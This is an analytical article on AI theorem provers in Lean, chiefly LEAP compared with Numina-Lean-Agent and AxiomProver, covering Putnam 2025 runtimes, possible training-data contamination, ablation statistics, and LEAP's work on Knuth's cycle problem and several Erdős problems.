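LEAP took 3,067 fewer minutes in total than Numina-Lean-Agent, but A5 accounts for 1,918 of those minutes, or 63%. B6 and B4 account for most of the rest. On the other nine problems, LEAP took 534 minutes and Numina-Lean-Agent 744. Numina-Lean-Agent was faster on A2, A6, B1 and B3, though by only a minute on A6. The median times were much closer than the totals, at 61 minutes for LEAP and 93 for Numina-Lean-Agent.

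LEAP's lead over AxiomProver is more consistent. LEAP was faster on every problem except B3, and no single problem accounts for much more than a fifth of the difference.

Kung and colleagues say that differences in models and settings prevent a controlled comparison of the systems' designs. LEAP used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. Numina-Lean-Agent relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from another company, and AxiomProver ran in December 2025. A newer model may need fewer attempts, and a model on faster servers will finish the same work sooner.

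The systems also differ in how much they run in parallel. Numina-Lean-Agent worked strictly in sequence, while Axiom describes AxiomProver as an ensemble of several agents. On A5, LEAP used 10 million tokens in 122 minutes, or about 1,400 per second. One copy of a large model normally generates tokens far more slowly than that, so either LEAP ran many calls in parallel or the count includes input tokens. A shorter runtime doesn't necessarily mean less computation, because parallel calls reduce only the runtime.

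LEAP needed two rollouts for A5, and Kung and colleagues don't say whether its time of 122 minutes covers both. Liu and colleagues write that Numina-Lean-Agent got stuck in several earlier experiments before they adopted a subagent, but don't say whether its time of 2,040 minutes includes those experiments.

On the Lean community's forum, Joseph Myers asked whether people had chosen the subagent and the budgets after seeing how earlier attempts went, which would make the result closer to a collaboration between humans and AI. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, replied that the agent itself had decided to separate the subgoal, and that the team had worked out the budgets after the proofs were finished. This reply seems inconsistent with the paper, which presents the subagent as the team's response to failed experiments.

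The table also shows that a problem's difficulty for people poorly predicts its difficulty for a prover. More contestants got full marks on B1 than on any other problem, yet LEAP took 113 minutes to prove it, longer than any other problem except A5. In B1, every point of the plane is red or green, and the center of any circle through three points of the same color also has that color. The task is to prove that all the points are the same color. A person can do this in a short proof by reflecting a few points across lines and checking their colors. In Lean, the prover has to establish each distance and each circle's center from coordinates or from mathlib's geometry.

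LEAP spent almost the same time on A2 and A4, although 258 of the top contestants earned full marks on A2 and only six did on A4. Much of the work in A2 is proving inequalities that look obvious on a graph. AxiomProver solved A4 by choosing 2,025 directions in space so that only neighboring ones are perpendicular, counting the last and first as neighbors. Each matrix projects onto one of these directions. Finding this construction is the hard part for a person, but most of AxiomProver's Lean proof checks that the directions are perpendicular only when they should be.

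### Whether Gemini had seen the solutions

Solutions to all 12 problems were online well before LEAP's model came out. According to Kedlaya's *Putnam Archive*, solutions could be posted there from just before midnight on the Monday after the contest, which was 8 December 2025. Axiom announced the release of its Lean proofs on 8 January 2026, and Lean's package index, Reservoir, dates the release of the code to 9 January (*Putnam2025*, 2026). Liu announced Numina-Lean-Agent, with its code and solutions, on 20 January.

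Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, about a month later. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, 11 months before the contest. If that date covers all of the training data, the data can't include these solutions or the new problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, which became public in November 2025. Developers sometimes use newer material in the later stages of training, though, so the stated cutoff makes a leak unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

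Gemini failed to prove any of the problems in 128 attempts each, which is further evidence that it had not memorized the published Lean code. This is weaker evidence that it had not memorized the ideas behind the proofs, since a model could remember an argument and still be unable to write it in Lean without feedback. AxiomProver's eight proofs from the day of the exam do not raise this concern, because nobody had published solutions yet.

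Bhargava and colleagues point out that the result in A5 is a theorem of Niven, which de Bruijn proved independently in a 1970 paper. Even without a leak, a model's training data could have included the theorem and a proof, but the model would still have had to translate that proof into Lean.

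## Which parts of LEAP produce the gain

LEAP revises proofs in response to Lean's error messages, shares lemmas between plans through a graph, and uses a reviewer to reject unhelpful lemmas. Kung and colleagues tested revision on the 30 Basic problems of Lean-IMO-Bench, lemma sharing on all 60 problems in the benchmark, and the reviewer on a single Putnam problem.

### Revising a proof with error messages

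For the revision experiment, the team ran LEAP's direct stage alone, in which the model tries to prove the whole theorem without dividing it into lemmas. Each model wrote one proof per problem and could revise it up to 20 times after reading the compiler's errors. The table compares the results with the models' 128 fresh attempts:

| Model | 128 fresh attempts | One attempt with up to 20 revisions |
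|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 11 of 30 (36.6%) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 3 of 30 (10.0%) | 2 of 30 (6.6%) |

Gemini solved 11 problems by revising its proofs, nearly twice as many as it solved with fresh attempts, while writing at most 21 versions of each proof instead of 128. The table understates the effect of revising, because a single fresh attempt succeeds only 4.6% of the time, or about 1.4 problems in 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini had failed at least five of the 11 problems in all 128 fresh attempts.

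Revision can help a lot because a failed proof may be mostly correct. Suppose a proof has 60 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. A fresh attempt has about a 5% chance of being entirely right, but on average it contains only three wrong steps. Starting again discards the correct steps too. A model that can fix one error per revision will usually finish after a few revisions, unless an error shows that the whole plan was wrong.

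In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), Requena, Letson and colleagues found the same pattern on other problems. They built a deliberately simple agent, added one feature at a time, and ran each version at least twice on 100 random Putnam problems. Letting the agent revise its last proof gave the largest gain, followed by a better memory of earlier attempts, and then tools for searching mathlib and the web.

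They also found that a model's success in fresh attempts does not reliably predict how well it uses feedback. Claude and Gemini models each solved around 5% of the problems within 20 fresh attempts, but inside the agent the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Gemini models often tried to load parts of mathlib that did not exist in the current version, even though the prompt specified the version. These mistakes made up 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. LEAP's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is newer and may not make them as often.

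These results support Kung and colleagues' view that reading errors and revising is a different skill from writing Lean in one go. The researchers also conclude that Goedel-Prover does not benefit from feedback, but their experiment can't show this. It compares 21 versions of one proof with 128 fresh attempts, and the two scores differ by a single problem. Feedback might have helped Goedel-Prover a little, but not enough to make up for 107 fewer attempts. A fairer baseline would be 21 fresh attempts.

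It is also unclear how much of Gemini's gain comes from error messages alone. LEAP's direct stage includes a prose proof and LeanSearch, and the fresh attempts may have had neither. But Xu and colleagues' simple loop had no library search and solved 12 Basic problems in only eight turns, so error messages can produce a gain of this size without it.

### Sharing lemmas between plans

To test the graph, Kung and colleagues built a version of LEAP that follows the same procedure but keeps its plans in a tree, so they can't share lemmas. This version solved 34 of the 60 problems, compared with 42 for the full system:

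| Field | Basic, tree | Basic, graph | Advanced, tree | Advanced, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Number theory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Combinatorics | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Geometry | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| All fields | 22 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

A language model's output varies from run to run, so testing either version again could give a different score. Kung and colleagues report one score for each version and don't say how much the scores vary. The full system's score is based on two rollouts per problem.

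Both versions tried the same 60 problems, which allows a more sensitive comparison than separate sets would. Only the problems that one version solved and the other failed are evidence that either is better. If the versions had worked on separate sets of 60, eight extra solutions would be weak evidence, because the difference of 13 percentage points would have a 95% margin of about 17 points either way, and the true difference could easily be zero.

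The table shows that in every field except Advanced combinatorics, either the graph version solved every problem or the tree version solved none, so the tree version can't have solved any problem there that the graph version failed. The graph version solved eight problems in those fields that the tree version didn't. In Advanced combinatorics, each version solved two problems, which may or may not be the same two.

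If sharing lemmas made no difference, each of these wins would be equally likely to go to either version. The chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. If the versions solved entirely different problems in Advanced combinatorics, the split would be ten to two, and the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 3.9%. So sharing lemmas probably helps.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. With eight wins to none, the standard error of the difference is

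√(8 − 8²/60) / 60 ≈ 4.4 percentage points

which gives a 95% range of roughly 5 to 22 points, or 3 to 13 problems out of 60. With ten wins to two, the range widens to between 2.5 and 24 points. These figures assume that both versions had the same budget and that the team did not tune the graph version on these problems or choose the better of several runs.

Kung and colleagues write that the improvement is especially pronounced in harder categories such as Advanced algebra and number theory. The evidence is weak, since the tree version lost two of eight problems in Basic combinatorics, as many as in Advanced algebra. Neither half of the benchmark is conclusive by itself. Three wins to none on the Basic set would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and five to none on the Advanced set about 6% of the time.

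The team credits the gain to lemmas that LEAP proposes early and to less repeated work. The tree version loses both advantages, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. The distinction matters because a larger budget could make up for repeated work but might not make up for a useful lemma that the model never proposes again. Counting how often LEAP's finished proofs reuse a lemma from another branch would help separate the two effects.

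Simpler kinds of memory can also help an agent that has no lemma graph. Requena and colleagues compared showing such an agent its last five attempts with letting it keep short notes on what it had learned. With notes, it produced 7% more proofs at 20% lower cost, and its results varied half as much between runs. Nobody has tested whether such notes would help LEAP's tree version, which lacks shared lemmas, recover some of the eight problems it lost.

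### The reviewer and problem A5

Kung and colleagues tested the reviewer only on A5, the Putnam problem about zigzag permutations. LEAP proved it within two rollouts with the reviewer, but failed in all eight rollouts without the reviewer.

In the representative failure they print, the agent went in a circle while trying to show that two sets of permutations, A and B, are the same size:

| Goal | What it states | How the agent proved it |
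|---|---|---|
| `perms_a_equiv_b_card` | A and B are the same size. | It replaced both sizes with longer expressions and cited the lemma below. |
| `valid_perms_end_eq_sigma_card` | The two longer expressions are equal. | It replaced both expressions with the sizes of A and B and cited the lemma below. |
| `card_perms_a_eq_card_perms_b` | A and B are the same size. | It left the proof as `sorry`. |

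Both replacements rely on the same two equations, one for A and one for B. Lean's `rw` tactic replaces the left side of an equation with its right side, and an arrow before the equation's name reverses the direction. The agent's second proof omits the arrows used in the first, so it undoes the first replacement. Each proof takes two lines, and Lean correctly accepts both. The last lemma matches the original goal, including the order of its variables.

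*NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover with the kind of text comparison that would have caught this duplicate. The prover works one tactic at a time and discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path to the original theorem. The comparison ignores names, spacing and the order of goals. Discarding these tactics is safe because any proof of the repeated goal would also prove the earlier one directly. In one representative run, the check rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

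LEAP failed on A5 partly because its lemma sharing did not merge goals with identical statements. If it had, its existing check for cycles would have rejected the sketch.

Duplicates can be harder to spot. *ImProver 2* (2026), a paper on improving finished proofs, describes a stricter test that expands definitions and standardizes variable names before comparing statements. It can therefore also detect a subgoal that merely restates its parent in different terms. The test might still miss the middle lemma in the A5 failure, because the agent reached that lemma through two cited equations, and expanding definitions may not be enough to show that the two forms match.

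Breaking the loop might not have led to a proof, because the agent would still have needed a better plan. A duplicate check can't detect whether a new lemma is false or harder than the goal, but a language model can at least try to judge this. The team compared the reviewer only with no check at all, so their results don't show how much that judgment adds over a duplicate check. They also don't say how many of the eight failures followed the printed pattern.

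One success in two rollouts with the reviewer, against none in eight without it, is also weak statistical evidence. If the reviewer made no difference and one of the ten rollouts succeeded, there would be a 20% chance that it was one of the two with the reviewer. The printed loop makes a real effect more plausible than the numbers alone do. But A5 is an extreme case, and we can't estimate from it how many of the other 71 problems in the two main tests needed the reviewer.

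### How much each step adds

The scores on the Basic set form a ladder from fresh attempts to the full system:

| Version | Basic problems solved | Tries per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without feedback | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 128 attempts |
| LEAP's direct stage | 11 of 30 (36.6%) | 1 attempt, up to 20 revisions |
| LEAP with a tree | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | Probably 2 rollouts |
| LEAP with a graph | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | 2 rollouts |

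The largest step, from 11 problems to 22, is also the hardest to interpret. It adds the division into lemmas, the reviewer and probably a second rollout, but also a much larger budget, since the direct stage stops after 20 revisions. More tries would probably have raised the direct stage's score.

LEAP needed lemmas in its 2025 Putnam runs. The June version of the paper reports between 8 and 211 active nodes in the graph for each problem. LEAP divides a goal only after a direct attempt fails, so the direct stage must have failed on all 12 theorems. It is unknown whether the direct stage would have succeeded with more revisions.

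Xu and colleagues' loop, which never divides a theorem into separate goals, is better evidence of what a longer direct attempt can do. The best of its eight configurations solved 31 problems overall, nearly matching the 34 solved by LEAP's tree version. On the Basic set, it solved 21 and LEAP solved 22.

Feedback from Lean therefore seems to produce most of the gain. LEAP solved 35 more problems than Gemini did in 128 fresh attempts, and the loop's eight configurations each solved between 17 and 24 more. Shared lemmas account for about eight of LEAP's 35, so the division into lemmas and the reviewer account for only a few, at least on this benchmark. Those two parts may matter more for longer proofs such as A5, where a single file can run to thousands of lines.

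This estimate combines results from two papers that used different prompts and budgets. A comparison at equal compute is missing. It would run Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same number of tokens per problem in four setups: fresh attempts, one long revision loop with LeanSearch, LEAP with a tree, and LEAP with a graph. It would also test both versions of LEAP with and without the reviewer, and repeat every run several times.

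Other teams have run parts of this experiment on their own systems. In *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) kept the model fixed and removed features from their agent. Removing the separation between planning a proof and building it lowered the agent's score by about 12 percentage points, roughly as much as removing its tool-based design.

Jain and colleagues came closest to the missing comparison when they tested LEVER against an agent that works on the whole proof in one long conversation. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a budget of $3 per problem. On 80 Putnam problems, LEVER solved 77 and the single-conversation agent solved 64, and LEVER's average cost was 34% lower. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter contexts. LEVER starts a new conversation for each goal instead of rereading one growing history, so it reads less than half as many input tokens as the single-conversation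 agent.

The choice of problems may have favored LEVER somewhat. Jain and colleagues selected them by how much the single-conversation agent had spent on them in an earlier run, and some may have been expensive only because that agent was unlucky. LEVER also writes a prose plan first and, unlike LEAP, uses estimates of effort to choose what to work on. The result is good evidence that dividing a proof into lemmas can be worth its cost, but it doesn't show how much of LEAP's lead would remain at equal compute.

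## Research problems: Knuth's cycles and Erdős's questions

Contest organizers choose problems they know how to solve, but a research question may have no short answer, or none that anyone can find. Kung and colleagues therefore also ran LEAP on a problem from the computer scientist Donald Knuth and on questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A prover can contribute to research by translating a known proof into Lean, by finding its own proof of a settled result, or by settling an open question. In a translation, the prover already has the argument. If it starts from the statement of a settled result, it has to find an argument, but somebody already knows that one exists. With an open question, nobody knows whether the statement is even true. The LEAP paper's research results do not include an answer to an open question:

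| Problem | What LEAP started from | What LEAP did |
|---|---|---|
| One step in Knuth's problem, for even m | Lean statement and prose proof | Translated a proof |
| Erdős problem 457 | Lean statement and a model's reconstruction of the known proof | Translated a proof |
| Nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved | Lean statements only | Proved settled results again |

### Three tours of a cube

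Knuth's problem concerns a cube of m × m × m points. Each point has coordinates i, j and k, which run from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. When m is 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows.

The task is to color every arrow with one of three colors so that the arrows of each color form a single closed tour that visits every point once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. Simply giving each direction its own color fails because following only the arrows that raise i leads back to the start after m steps, so that color forms m² short loops instead of one long tour.

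Grouping the points into layers by the sum i + j + k, again with wraparound, makes the problem much easier to analyze. There are m layers of m² points each. Every arrow raises the sum by 1, so every tour passes through the layers in order and returns to its starting layer every m steps. A tour therefore visits all m³ points if its returns to one layer visit all m² points there before any repeats. Two coordinates identify a point within a layer, so the question becomes one about a walk on an m × m grid.

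### Who solved the odd and even cases

Knuth (2026) writes in *Claude's Cycles* that the problem came up while he was writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. He had solved it for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16. The case m = 2 was already known to be impossible. Stappers then gave the general question to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and repeatedly reminded it to record its progress. After about an hour and 31 rounds of exploration, Claude wrote a program that produced valid tours for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the program for all odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that the construction works for every odd m.

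Knuth's proof shows why this construction needs m to be odd. In one part of the first tour, the coordinate k rises by 2 each time the tour returns to the layer where the sum is 0. If m is 5, k takes the values 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, which covers every possible value. If m were 6, k would take the values 0, 2, 4 and then return to 0 without reaching the odd values.

Claude found individual solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general pattern for even m, and Stappers eventually stopped the search. Other people using other models settled the even case within days. On 4 March 2026, Ho Boon Suan sent Knuth a program that GPT-5.3-Codex had written for even m from 8 upward. Ho had tested it for every even m up to 200 and for some values between 400 and 2,000. He then asked GPT-5.4 Pro for a proof, and according to Knuth's revised note of 16 March, the model wrote a 14-page paper that Ho did not have to edit.

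That paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), uses the layers described above. GPT-5.3-Codex's coloring follows a trivial pattern in every layer except two, which join what would otherwise be separate loops. The proof then reduces the problem to three walks on one layer, one for each tour. Another paper from March, *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026), proves that a solution exists for every m from 3 upward, odd or even.

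Knuth's question therefore had a complete answer three months before LEAP appeared. GPT-5.3-Codex's rule is complicated, however, so there was still interest in simpler solutions. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude agents, found a much simpler rule for even m and checked it by computer up to m = 2,000. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) report in *Stellar Colosseum* that a proof for every even m was still missing. Their system, which uses many model calls to write long prose proofs, then produced a 46-page draft proof for this rule and a 75-page draft for a second simple rule.

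Kung and colleagues thank four researchers, including Lin and Woodruff, for the prose proof they used for the even case. They refer readers to the same researchers' repository, and the accompanying manuscript describes its proofs as generated by Gemini. A model therefore appears to have written the proof that people supplied to LEAP. This makes formalization more useful, since a long draft from a language model may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

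### One grid walk in 5,000 lines of Lean

LEAP formalized part of the argument for one of the three tours, proving that the tour's walk on the m × m grid is a single cycle of length m². According to Kung and colleagues, the prose argument for this part takes about 20 pages, and LEAP's Lean proof is more than 5,000 lines long.

The Lean statement defines the walk directly. Let m = 2h, and let (x, y) be position y in row x, where both numbers wrap around from m − 1 to 0. In most rows, the walk goes from y to y − 1 at each step until it reaches the row's exit, and then moves to row x + 1. In rows h + 1 and h + 4, it goes from y to y − 2 along part of the row. Rows h + 1, h + 2 and h + 3 also have exits that don't fit the usual pattern.

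These definitions are simple enough to follow by hand. For m = 12, a walk that starts at position 0 of row 0 visits the grid in this order:

| Row | Positions in the order visited |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 to 6 | Every position, counting down from 12 − x |
| 7 | 5, 3, 1, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| 8 and 9 | 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 10 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 |
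| 11 | 1, 0, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

The walk visits all 12 positions of a row before moving to the next row, and from row 11 it returns to its starting point, so it is a single cycle of 144 steps. In row 7, for example, the walk visits the odd positions 5, 3 and 1, wraps around to 11, moves down one position at a time to 6, and then visits the even positions it skipped.

The same pattern holds for larger even m. In the two rows where the walk skips positions, it visits those of one parity first and the others after wrapping around. Which parity comes first depends on whether h is even or odd. This argument, written out carefully, proves LEAP's theorem in about a page.

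The 5,000 lines are therefore a poor measure of how hard the theorem is. Some of the 20 pages may explain where the grid walk comes from, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. Much of the proof's length may also come from the argument LEAP was given. The result still shows that LEAP can keep a very long formal proof consistent, as this one is more than twice as long as its longest Putnam proof, which was about 2,000 lines. It is weaker evidence that LEAP can handle research mathematics that is difficult in itself.

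LEAP's theorem assumes that h is at least 6, so it covers m = 12, 14, 16 and so on. It omits m = 10, although the paper describes the construction as valid from m = 10 and the row-by-row argument works there too.

To confirm the even case of this solution to Knuth's problem in Lean, someone would still have to define the coloring of the cube and prove that it gives every arrow exactly one color. They would also have to prove that m steps of the tour through the cube match one step of the grid walk, because LEAP's statement covers only the grid. The other two tours need the same work. The small values of m would be the easiest part, since Stappers had already found solutions for all of them.

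Knuth reports that Kim Morrison, from the Lean community, had formalized Knuth's proof that Claude's construction for the odd case is correct and posted the result by 4 March, within days of Knuth's first note.

### Erdős 457

Erdős problem 457 is about the primes that divide the product of the first log n or so integers after n, where log is the natural logarithm. The question is whether there is some fixed ε > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, every prime up to (2 + ε) log n divides that product. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 457* states the question in both prose and Lean.

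For example, log 153 is about 5.03, so for n = 153 the integers are 154, 155, 156, 157 and 158. Their product is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The first prime that doesn't divide it is 17, which is more than three times log n. One such example doesn't settle the problem, which asks whether the ratio of this prime to log n exceeds 2 by a fixed margin for infinitely many n.

The 2 comes from a simple construction. Let L = log n. Any L consecutive integers include a multiple of each prime up to L, so all of those primes divide their product. To include larger primes, choose n so that n + 1 is the product of all primes between L and roughly 2L. By the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are, this product is about e^L, the right size because e^L = n. All primes up to roughly 2 log n then divide the product of the L consecutive integers starting at n + 1.

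This construction packs all the larger primes into the single number n + 1. Spreading them over the other integers in the run should reach further. A prime p between L and 3L divides one of the L integers with probability L/p, which is at least 1/3. There are about 2L/log L such primes. If they behaved independently, the chance that all of them divide the product would be at least

(1/3)^(2L/log L)

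For large L, this is far greater than 1/e^L, and there are about e^L candidates of the right size, so many values of n should be suitable. But this argument is heuristic, because it treats the primes as independent random events. A proof has to show that such values of n exist.

In the June version of the paper, Kung and colleagues described problem 457 as a graph theory question about triangle-free graphs. In the appendix, they correctly described it as a number theory problem and gave the Lean statement. The mistaken description doesn't affect the proof, because Lean checks the proof against the statement in the code.

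The June version also described LEAP's work in two different ways. It said that LEAP derived the known proof from first principles, but concluded that LEAP could translate existing literature into formal proofs. The November version makes clear that LEAP received a language model's reconstruction of the known proof. LEAP's contribution was therefore to formalize that argument, including any details it left out.

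In June, one of LEAP's authors posted that the system had solved another Erdős question, problem 527, without web search. The paper's case studies don't include that problem. Without web search, LEAP couldn't have looked up a proof during the run, but the problem may already have been solved, and LEAP may have had a prose proof to work from. The post is therefore much weaker evidence than a published Lean proof with a full account of what LEAP received.

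### Nine known successes

Kung and colleagues added a harder test in the November version, giving LEAP the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. LEAP proved all nine without reference proofs or web search.

This is better evidence of mathematical ability than the work on problem 457, because LEAP had to find the arguments itself. Memorization is also unlikely if LEAP used Gemini 3.1 Pro, as it did in the main tests, because Google released that model about three months before the AlphaProof Nexus paper appeared.

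AlphaProof Nexus had to find its nine successes among 353 problems without knowing which ones it could prove. Kung and colleagues instead started with problems that another agent had already proved, so they knew that each Lean statement had a proof and that a system built on Gemini could find it. If LEAP got stuck, they had good reason to let it continue. With an ordinary open problem, a failed run could mean that the prover needs more time, that the problem is far too hard, or that the statement is false.

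If a serious attempt costs $300, trying only the nine problems known to have been solved would cost $2,700, while trying all 353 would cost about $106,000.

LEAP's result suggests that it would have solved these nine problems in a search of all 353 if it had spent as much on every problem as it spent on the nine. The result doesn't show how many others LEAP would have solved, because the test included only problems that another system had already solved. Such a test can reveal problems that LEAP fails to solve, but not problems that only LEAP can solve.

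The test also provides little evidence about the value of LEAP's lemma graph, because the basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus, which has no such graph, also solved all nine problems when given enough attempts. LEAP's success would be stronger evidence if LEAP had needed far less computation.

A benchmark that includes unsolved problems can measure what this test leaves out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* has 68 problems posed or studied by Erdős, and AI systems must write complete proofs or disproofs in Lean. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, selected them. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68. Epoch AI keeps a list of published solutions partly because later models may be trained on them. A model trained on a solution may only be repeating a known argument when it solves that problem.

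### What Lean cannot check about a statement

All of these results depend on whether the Lean statement means what a mathematician intended. Problem 457 shows how a small change could turn a research question into an exercise. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's online collection of conjectures stated in Lean, correctly uses the natural logarithm for the number of consecutive integers. A careless writer might use Lean's whole-number logarithm to base 2 instead:

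```lean
Finset.Icc 1 ⌊Real.log n⌋₊  -- i runs from 1 to log n, rounded down
Finset.Icc 1 (Nat.log 2 n)  -- i runs from 1 to log₂ n, rounded down
```

Both lines are valid Lean. The base-2 logarithm is about 1.44 times the natural one, so the second line gives a longer run of integers. With L = log n as before, the run now contains a multiple of every prime up to 1.44L. Choosing n + 1 to be the product of the primes between 1.44L and 2.44L covers the rest, and that product is still about e^L. If the bound on the primes still used the natural logarithm, this simple construction would cover every prime up to about 2.44 log n and answer the question with ε = 0.4. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not solve the original problem. Something similar happened with problem 125 in the AlphaProof Nexus run, where the agent's first proof was correct but relied on a different reading of "density"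 from the one in the corrected statement.

LEAP's theorem about Knuth's problem carries a similar risk. The grid walk is supposed to describe one of the tours through the cube, but its formulas could be wrong, and Lean would still confirm that the walk is a single cycle. Comparing the walk with the tour for, say, m = 12, 14 and 16 would catch most errors in the formulas. Ruling out an error for every even m would require a proof in Lean that the walk correctly describes the tour.

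A Lean statement of the even case also has to exclude m = 2. Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, the Formal Conjectures entry for Knuth's problem, introduces the graph for every m from 2 upward and notes that a solution for m = 2 is impossible. A statement that included m = 2 would therefore be false, and a prover could disprove it using a graph with eight points without settling any of the cases that interested Knuth.

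A statement can also be correct while its description is out of date. In May 2026, the same entry still listed the even case as open, two months after GPT-5.4 Pro's proof. A team that relied on the entry could have proved a known result again and announced it as the solution to an open problem. Lean can check the proof, but someone has to search the literature to find out whether the result is new.

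## The November 2026 revision and the comparison with a coding agent

LEAP's scores on its two main tests are the same in the June and November versions of the paper. It solved all 12 Putnam problems and 42 of the 60 problems in Lean-IMO-Bench. In November, Kung and colleagues changed what they present as new about the system, how they treat earlier results, and which other systems they compare it with.

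| Subject | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is new about LEAP | It succeeds with general-purpose models alone | It keeps goals, plans and lemmas in a persistent AND-OR graph |
| The perfect Putnam scores of AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent | Closed and "scientifically unverifiable" | Accepted |
| Numina-Lean-Agent on Lean-IMO-Bench | No comparison | A baseline, with two different models |
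| LEAP's Lean-IMO-Bench score in the abstract | 70% | 83.3% on the Basic set, 56.7% on the Advanced set |

The revision also corrects the account of Erdős problem 457 and adds runtimes for the Putnam problems.

The two new percentages describe the same 42 proofs, 25 in the Basic set and 17 in the Advanced set. They are more informative than the combined figure because they show that LEAP failed on nearly half of the harder problems. The body of the November paper still describes a rise from under 10% to 70%, although those two figures use different measures.

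The June text already credited the graph with LEAP's Putnam score, but presented the use of general-purpose models as the main advance. The November claim is narrower and easier to test, since one can remove lemma sharing and keep the model. The main evidence for it is that LEAP solved 42 problems with shared lemmas and 34 without them. Seed-Prover could already store lemmas and combine them across different attempts at a problem, but LEAP's graph also records which plans need which lemmas.

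### When the earlier Putnam results became public

The June description of Numina-Lean-Agent was wrong. Liu announced the system on the Lean community's forum on 20 January 2026, more than four months before the LEAP paper, and linked to a public repository with the code and the Putnam proofs. Another forum member noted that the code had an MIT license, which lets anyone use and change it. The next day, Liu added that the prompts were in the repository too. One member tried the online demo within hours of the announcement, and another had complained about the installation instructions by the end of the month.

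The same announcement described the agent as "built entirely on generic, accessible foundation models" and contrasted it with systems that rely on special training. So when LEAP presented this approach as its main novelty in June, another team had already made the same claim publicly, with a perfect Putnam score to support it. The machine-learning conference ICML later listed the Numina-Lean-Agent paper among its 2026 posters.

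AxiomProver fits the June description better, but only partly. When Axiom released its Lean proofs on 8 January, it said a technical report on the prover would follow. Without that report, outsiders couldn't tell how the system had found the proofs, but they could still check them. Reservoir, Lean's package index, records that the code builds with Lean 4.21.0.

A published Lean proof can settle whether the theorem is true, but readers can't tell from it how much help people gave, how many runs failed first, or what the successful run cost. Open code makes those questions easier to investigate, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the run. On the forum, Patrick Massot asked what "open source" meant for an agent that relied on Claude, Gemini and GPT, since companies control those models and can withdraw them. LEAP likewise depends on Gemini, and its paper doesn't mention releasing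 the agent's code. By the standard that Kung and colleagues applied in June, LEAP was less open than Numina-Lean-Agent.

### Numina-Lean-Agent on Lean-IMO-Bench

For the November version, Kung and colleagues tested Numina-Lean-Agent on the benchmark in two setups. One used Claude Opus 4.5, the model its developers had chosen to direct it. In the other, the LEAP team adapted it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that LEAP uses. The table adds the results of the simple revision loop that Xu and colleagues tested with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 60 problems:

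| System | Main model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 of 60 (70.0%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 of 60 (60.0%) |
| LEAP without lemma sharing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 of 60 (56.7%) |
| Revision loop, best version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 of 60 (51.7%) |
| Revision loop, weakest version with 32 turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 of 60 (40.0%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |

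LEAP's structure looks very valuable when the systems being compared use the same model. LEAP solved more than twice as many problems as Numina-Lean-Agent, and the difference of 22 is very unlikely to be luck. LEAP failed on 18 problems, two of which have false Lean statements, so Numina-Lean-Agent can have solved at most 16 problems that LEAP didn't. If it solved all 16, LEAP solved 38 that Numina-Lean-Agent didn't. A split as uneven as 38 to 16 would happen less than 1% of the time if the two systems were equally good. The same difference of 22 would be even less likely if each system had solved fewer problems that the other didn't.

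If the comparison instead uses each system as its developers intended, LEAP's lead shrinks to six problems. The strength of that evidence depends on which problems each system solved. If LEAP solved everything that Numina-Lean-Agent did and six more, a split of six to none would happen by chance about 3% of the time between equally good systems. If Numina-Lean-Agent solved one problem that LEAP missed, the split would be seven to one and the chance 7%. If it solved two, the split would be eight to two and the chance 11%.

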